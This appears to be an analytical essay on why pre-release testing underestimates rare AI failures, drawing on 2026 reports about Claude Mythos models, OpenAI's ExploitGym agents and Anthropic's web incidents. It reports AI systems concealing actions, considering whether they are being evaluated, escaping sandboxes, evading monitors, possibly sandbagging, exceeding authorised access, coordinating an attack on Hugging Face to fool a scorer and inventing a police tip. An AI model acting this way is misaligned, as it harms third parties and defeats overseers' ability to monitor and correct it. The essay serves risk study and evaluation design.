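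The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) states that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The 96% is not directly comparable with the figures for GPT-5.2, because considering whether a test is under way is weaker than concluding that it is. AISI still had very few runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 did not consider the question.

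The same review found that models can now do more without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong school competitor about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave subjects out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

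This is a problem for Deployment Simulation because its graders read the model's reasoning. By OpenAI's definition, a model fabricates a fact when it presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. If the next model no longer writes such doubts down, the grader will find fewer fabrications in both the simulated and the real replies. The forecast would still agree with the rate measured after release, but both would be too low. Comparing the two can therefore reveal an unrealistic simulation, but not misbehaviour that the grader misses both times.

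AISI found that monitoring a model's actions, rather than its reasoning, has also become less effective. It told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all runs. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards for the test, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

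### Failures too rare or too new to appear

Williams and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, but it could still happen repeatedly once the model is in wide use. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe risks.

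The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive than the forecasts. The team assumed that its automated search would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The search found none, so the team ruled out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. A failure just below that threshold would happen more than 2,800 times in 100 million conversations. According to a retrospective check, the search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

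Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This could reveal rarer failures if something in the old conversations can trigger them. It would not help with failures that depend on new abilities. People give a model tasks they think it can do, so conversations with an older model contain few of the tasks they will give a much more capable one.

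OpenAI ran into this problem with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. After several incidents, it paused the model's use inside the company and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because steps that are each permissible can add up to a harmful result. It also built new tests from the failures. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but OpenAI could write the tests only because the failures had already happened.

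## Claude Mythos Preview: better average scores and higher assessed risk

Anthropic, like OpenAI, discovered some of the most worrying behaviour of one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, through its own staff's use of it. People across the company used the model for research, programming and security work before a small group of customers received it in April 2026. In the system card, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure", meaning that it came closest to behaving as Anthropic intends, but also wrote that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The accompanying *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeats both statements and rates the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

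### Good averages and a few reckless acts

According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, an outside summary, the final version of Claude Mythos Preview attempted something destructive in 0.3% of the cases that Anthropic examined. A separate study in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found the model less destructive than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The 0.3% average does not measure how much damage each attempt would do, since it counts the loss of a draft the same as the loss of a database.

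The severe incidents were rare, and all those Anthropic observed involved earlier versions of the model. In these incidents, the model generally took reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task a user had set. In rare cases, it also seemed to conceal what it had done. Early versions also did worse than Opus 4.6 in two outside tests. One version ran a simulated business much more aggressively when told to maximise profits. Another, given a record of AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them.

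Anthropic had not found the worst of this behaviour in its own evaluations. It appeared in early use, during complex work inside the company, and Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the model posed when staff began using it. The company had noticed loosely similar forms of cheating during training but could not tell how they would carry over to real use.

Anthropic then added training tasks that tempted the model to misbehave in these ways, for example by taking more access than it had permission for, and penalised it when it did. By the time of the risk report, Anthropic had seen no severe incident of this kind in the final version. How reassuring that is depends on how much the final version had been used by then. If earlier versions had caused one severe incident in every 100,000 uses, then by the rule of three Anthropic would need about 300,000 uses without one to show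 that the rate had fallen.

### Rate, exposure and severity

Anthropic explains the two statements by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. Such a guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice does, because the experienced guide leads harder climbs in more remote places. The same reasoning works for a model if we split its expected harm into three factors:

expected harm = failure rate per use × number of uses × average harm per failure

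An average alignment score mostly reflects the first factor. The table compares two imaginary models, with harm in arbitrary units.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | one-tenth |
| Number of uses | 100,000 | 2 million | 20 times |
| Expected failures | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Average harm per failure | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| Expected harm | 10 | 100 | 10 times |

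The newer model fails a tenth as often as the older one, but its total expected harm across all uses is ten times as high. It is still the better choice for someone with a single task, because its expected harm per use is half the older model's.

The factors also affect one another. Anthropic writes that because Mythos Preview was so reliable, staff came to use it more broadly, often with more access and less human supervision than they had given earlier models. A better average score therefore helped raise both the number of uses and the harm a failure could do. Anthropic could limit both by keeping the old restrictions, but it would lose much of the benefit of a more reliable model.

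The average harm must be taken over failures, and it can be much higher than the average over tasks. Suppose a tenth of a model's tasks are difficult, and that on these it fails ten times as often and each failure does 10 units of harm instead of 1. The harm a failure would do, averaged over all tasks, is 1.9 units. But the difficult tasks produce more than half of the failures, so the average failure does 5.7 units of harm. Mythos Preview's reckless acts generally occurred on difficult tasks, so a similar calculation may apply to it.

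Even the failure rate depends on what counts as a use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first found three incidents among about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth that the first search had missed, it searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million records is a rate of about one in 120 million.

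The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although the models' behaviour was the same. Most of the 481 million records probably gave the model no chance to do anything comparable. The first rate is more relevant to someone about to run a similar hacking test. Both rates also depend on how many incidents the searches caught. In the larger search, an automatic filter passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review, so Anthropic could have missed an incident at either stage.

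### Anthropic's case for accepting the risk

The risk report concerns sabotage by a model inside an organisation that relies heavily on it. The model might, for example, distort the results of safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. Sabotage causes harm only if the model attempts it and succeeds, so Anthropic separately estimates how likely Mythos Preview is to try and how likely Anthropic's monitoring and security are to stop it. The report's case rests on the model's average behaviour, on monitoring and on limits to the model's ability to hide what it does.

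Average behaviour is good evidence against what Anthropic calls coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims across most situations. A tendency that broad should show up in tests or in ordinary use by staff, unless the model can hide it. Earlier Claude models showed no sign of such aims after release, which is some reassurance. But Anthropic gave this record less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases.

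The same evidence is weaker against context-dependent misalignment, in which only narrow and rare inputs bring out harmful aims. A model with this problem may behave well everywhere else, so even an audit full of difficult scenarios can miss it. Anthropic tested this by training a model to put flaws in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same stored notes, and the audit failed to catch it. Anthropic's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, however, and the company argues that such narrow problems are less dangerous because the rare trigger would also have to coincide with a good opportunity to do harm, which it calls rare but possible.

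Monitoring is meant to catch what the audit misses. Another Claude model reviews records of staff use afterwards, including Mythos Preview's written reasoning. The main monitor flags about 1% of this traffic. A second stage discards 95% of those flags and sends about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. When Anthropic planted five records of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. With only five trials, the true share of such attacks it would pass on could be between about 30% and nearly 100%. The system also surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions in real use, but the second stage missed two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

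A monitor's average detection rate can hide a weak spot, just as a model's average score can. In several of Anthropic's tests, the monitor caught more than 90% of harmful attempts. A tester from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers risk losing control of advanced AI agents, then spent three weeks trying to get past it. The monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used the tester's best strategy. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover and use such a strategy reliably on its own, but accepted that the monitor's protection depended significantly on the model not knowing the monitor's weaknesses.

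### Would a rare saboteur try more than once?

Anthropic also argues that the monitor would probably get more than one chance. Suppose a model has n good opportunities for sabotage and independently takes each with probability p. The chance that it makes exactly one attempt is

np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

The probability of exactly one sabotage attempt is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it falls towards 37% as n grows. So with many opportunities, the chance that the model either never attempts sabotage or attempts it at least twice is at least 63%. Anthropic concludes that a model that attacked once would probably attack again.

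That conclusion does not follow for the rarest behaviour. At p = 1/n, where the expected number of attempts is one, the 63% consists of a 37% chance of no attempts and a 26% chance of two or more. Among models that attempt sabotage, 58% would do so only once, or 95% if the expected number of attempts is 0.1. Most models that make one attempt would make another only if the expected number exceeds about 1.3.

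The argument still implies a limit on the risk, because a model that rarely repeats sabotage also rarely attempts it. If the expected number of attempts is 0.1, the chance of exactly one attempt is only 9%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage, and spotting a second attempt helps only if people can still repair what the first one did. Anthropic says this layer of defence works for threats it can recover from. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but one unusual situation could prompt many copies of a model to act at the same time.

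### How well the model could hide

If Mythos Preview had harmful aims, it would have to keep them out of its written reasoning and visible actions to pass the audit and avoid detection by monitoring. Anthropic tested this ability with SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the model reasoned at length, its success rate rose to about 3.8%, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. When told to try only if confident of success, it attempted just one of the tasks and succeeded in about 35% of those attempts. It did not show the same ability to choose when to try in a second set of tasks.

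A capable saboteur could also try to act so rarely that no test of reasonable size would catch it. To test whether models could do this, Anthropic asked them to perform a harmless action at a particular low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do it when given an obvious source of random numbers and a method for using it. Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic conditions, without either aid, all the models almost stopped performing the action.

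This is useful evidence against deliberate rarity. It is much weaker evidence against failures that are rare because their trigger is rare, since a model can misbehave whenever a particular kind of prompt arrives without any skill at randomising. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model had performed badly on purpose. A technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. This might have taught the model to keep some thoughts out of its reasoning, and Anthropic did not know how large the effect was.

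Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic revised its outlook to be more cautious. It had originally written that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had an achievable path to doing so. In the revision, it claimed only an achievable path to significant improvement, and only for failures like those already found in Mythos Preview.

### Mythos 5 and the August risk report

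The argument from limited capability soon became harder to check. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a later model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no publicly available model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success.

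The tendency to go too far in pursuit of a task also persisted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed this and the incidents it had disclosed in July partly on poor operational security. It also said the models showed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

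In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a review on a personal blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and another model, which it calls Model 2, and makes its case in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also claims that harm from known misalignment should be low, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower problems.

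Several of these claims could fail together, as the separately written versions of one program did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A model that hides its aims well enough to pass the audit may well evade the monitor too. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The others are that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

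### METR's reviews

METR's first review of the August report appeared in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

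So METR accepted Anthropic's rating but not most of the reasoning behind it. This matters for the next model because reassurance based on limited capability ends once those limits are gone, while good evidence about a model's aims might still apply if it became more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact parts of the review or stop its publication, but did neither. After receiving Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes to wording and clarity but kept its conclusions.

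Anthropic gave METR much more information for a second review, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, so the wider access did not remove its doubts about how close the models were to the limits that made them safe.

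## Two incidents of 2026: many agents acting together and isolated acts on live websites

METR's low estimate of catastrophic risk applied to Anthropic's models as of July 2026. That same month, about 700 agents running OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an evaluation in which OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. A week later, one of Anthropic's smaller models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. What a failure rate can predict differs between the two incidents, because the agents in the first influenced one another while the model in the second acted alone.

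### The attack on Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it from 7 July. It ran them without the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what METR and Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to collaborate, and never intended to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol,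 a public model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of the agents had tasks that no model has ever solved. ExploitGym has 198 such tasks out of 898, and some of them are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when their task was harder or they had reasoned for longer.

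Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the answer would have passed. The agents' search for a way to fool this imagined scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 as trying to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's account emphasizes stealing solutions more. The two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, so the evidence that both motives were common is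 stronger than the evidence about which was the main one.

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated data, and another reproduced it and posted the method on the board. Participation among the agents there then rose from about 20% to over 90%. A few agents acted as coordinators, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

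Agents also pressured one another. In an earlier project on the board, one agent hesitated to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. Another told it that its score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent apparently agreed. Direct orders seem to have mattered less in the attack, since only 25 of the 100 agents took part even partly because they had been assigned to. A shared goal and a method that anyone could copy were probably enough for most.

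The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and refused to take part. The investigators found this case while searching samples of the records, so it doesn't show how common refusals were.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised the terms of the investigation. OpenAI had limited it to seven questions and a short period, and the investigators could not run the main model. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records. These limits weaken the conclusions about motives more than they weaken the count of agents, because the investigators could trace well over 95% of the messages to agents in their data.

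### Why the agents cannot be counted as independent trials

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Suppose someone had estimated beforehand that each agent had an independent 1% chance of joining such an attack. They would have expected 12 to join and considered more than 25 extremely unlikely.

Raising the estimate to 58%, the share that joined, gives the right total for this batch but still describes the behaviour badly. If each agent joined independently with that probability, nearly every batch would produce between about 665 and 735 attackers. But another batch might produce none, if no agent happened to find a way in.

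If an attack started in one batch out of every 100, and 700 of the 1,200 agents joined each time, an agent's average chance of joining across all batches would be 0.58%. There would be no attackers in 99 batches out of 100, whereas if agents acted independently at that average rate, fewer than one batch in 1,000 would have none.

If a developer tested one batch and found no attackers, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/1,200, or 0.25%, which is less than half the true average. The developer would then expect at most about three attackers in the next batch, when there would be either none or 700.

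Statisticians describe this clustering with a within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 when agents in the same group are no more alike than agents in different groups, and 1 when everyone in a group does the same thing. The first section showed that the average of n equally correlated scores, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent scores has a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average:

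m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,200 runs with a correlation of .5, m is 1,200/600.5, or about two. Adding another 10,000 agents to the same group would not help, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the imaginary example, ρ is about .58, so each batch is equivalent to fewer than two independent runs.

| Correlation within the group | Effective number of runs, out of 1,200 | Upper limit on the failure rate after no failures |
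|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| .001 | 546 | 0.55% |
| .01 | 92 | 3.2% |
| .1 | 10 | 26% |
| .5 | 2 | 78% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it treats the effective runs as actual independent runs. Even so, a correlation of .01, which would be hard to notice, makes the limit about 13 times higher.

In Epstein's studies, a person's scores all reflected a lasting tendency, which was what he wanted to measure. Here, the acts of agents in one batch share a cause that arose by accident, such as an agent finding a way in and posting it. Observing more agents in that batch measures the consequences of that accident more precisely, but provides almost no information about how often such accidents happen.

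Nobody can calculate ρ for the real incident, because a single batch does not show how much batches differ. The number of agents also depends partly on which ones are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, but they were 58% of those that used the message board.

Testers can learn more by running separate groups. With a correlation of .5 within each group, 120 isolated groups of ten agents are worth about 218 independent runs, compared with two for a single group of 1,200. However, groups of ten may be too small to show the behaviour. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way in, a group of ten has a 0.1% chance of containing one that does, and a group of 1,200 has an 11% chance. A good test would need many separate groups of realistic size, which would be expensive.

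An expected number of attackers is a much less useful forecast than two separate estimates: the chance that an attack starts, and how many agents join if it does. Testing agents one at a time could help estimate the chance of an attack starting, but it would show almost nothing about how many would join. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation has the same limitation, since it generates one reply per conversation and no agent can respond to another.

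### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI built a test of how readily models attack infrastructure outside their task only after the incident, so there is no earlier score to compare with the attack. Deployment Simulation would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood did not include the question of whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

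There were, however, earlier events of a similar kind. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to an internal service |
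| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the run, but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover the administrator access and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to Hugging Face |

The list contains only events that turned out to matter, so it reads like a steady build-up to the attack. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an attack.

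It is harder to argue that the evidence of 5 July looks alarming only in hindsight. By then, OpenAI knew that agents in the same evaluation had taken control of an internal service, so it was reasonable to expect them to try again. Predicting that hundreds would join an attack on another company would have been much harder, particularly since the managers in charge of the response did not yet understand how important the message board was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

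A count of earlier misbehaviour might still have given false comfort. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

There was also public evidence that agents break rules to finish tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in its May Frontier Risk Report. This made another incident likely but did not indicate how large it would be.

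OpenAI has since shut down the main model, restricted its research network and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it for an incident it already understood, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one.

In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public coding agent made models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure. We cannot infer that a future incident would involve seven attackers instead of 700, because the change might stop any agent from starting an attack, or it might make agents start attacks less often while leaving hundreds ready to follow.

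### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes a more scattered set of failures. It groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing the limits on a web-fetching tool. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier.

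The Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) reports that in most cases Claude could not finish a task as set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The false police tip seems different, because nothing was blocking the model.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

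Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the false tip never reached detectives because it was filtered out as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The public learned of the incident 83 days after it happened.

Anthropic presents these cases as examples, so they do not give a failure rate. A failure rate for the false tip would count only runs that landed on a page with a sensitive form, and random browsing might produce very few of them.

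Two related investigations report counts. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the three hacking incidents it disclosed in July involved six runs. That is about one in 23,500 of the runs it had reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. That is 21%, almost 5,000 times the rate in the runs Anthropic had reviewed. The models and conditions differed, and the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an average over Anthropic's runs would have been a very poor forecast for the institute's test.

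Neither count should be treated as a set of independent trials. Four of the six runs in the July count affected the same organisation. All four incidents, including the one Anthropic found later, came from evaluations built by one partner and shared the configuration mistake that put the models online. If the 43 runs in the institute's test were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 35%, but the runs shared a model and a set-up, so the plausible range is probably wider.

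The acts on ordinary websites are probably closer to independent, since nothing suggests that the models influenced one another, but they can still share a cause. The gap in the instructions that allowed the false tip presumably applied to every run of that task, whether or not the run reached a page where it mattered. The developer could therefore prevent the same failure in all of them with a single new rule about forms.

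### Whether Anthropic's tests had pointed to these acts

The model behind the false tip, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been public for nine months. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model lists tests of its safeguards, its safety when working autonomously, its broad alignment and its tendency to reward hack. These areas are all relevant, but the list is not enough to tell whether any result suggested that the model might invent evidence on a police website.

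Anthropic knew of a broader tendency in other models, including the recklessness of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had described in April. Its September assessment of the hacking incidents, which came almost two months after the false tip, again identified recklessness. It also identified what it calls biased reasoning, meaning that Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

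Some of the evidence for that assessment had existed for much longer. One of the four hacking incidents took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Staff might have found it by searching the records in the spring, but they would have had to know what to look for among a very large number of runs. Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

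The missing rule about forms was less obvious than it may seem. The instructions forbade five other kinds of action, and any such list will leave something out. Anthropic believes clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that real users give models ambiguous tasks every day.

By the end of August, Anthropic had introduced a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment or aggressively probe it, and alerts a person. The classifier might have stopped some of the hacking incidents, but it was not designed to catch a model filling in a form on a page it is allowed to visit. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. While access remains off, Claude can't send another false tip during those evaluations, but Anthropic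 also can't use them to measure how often Claude would send one on a real website.
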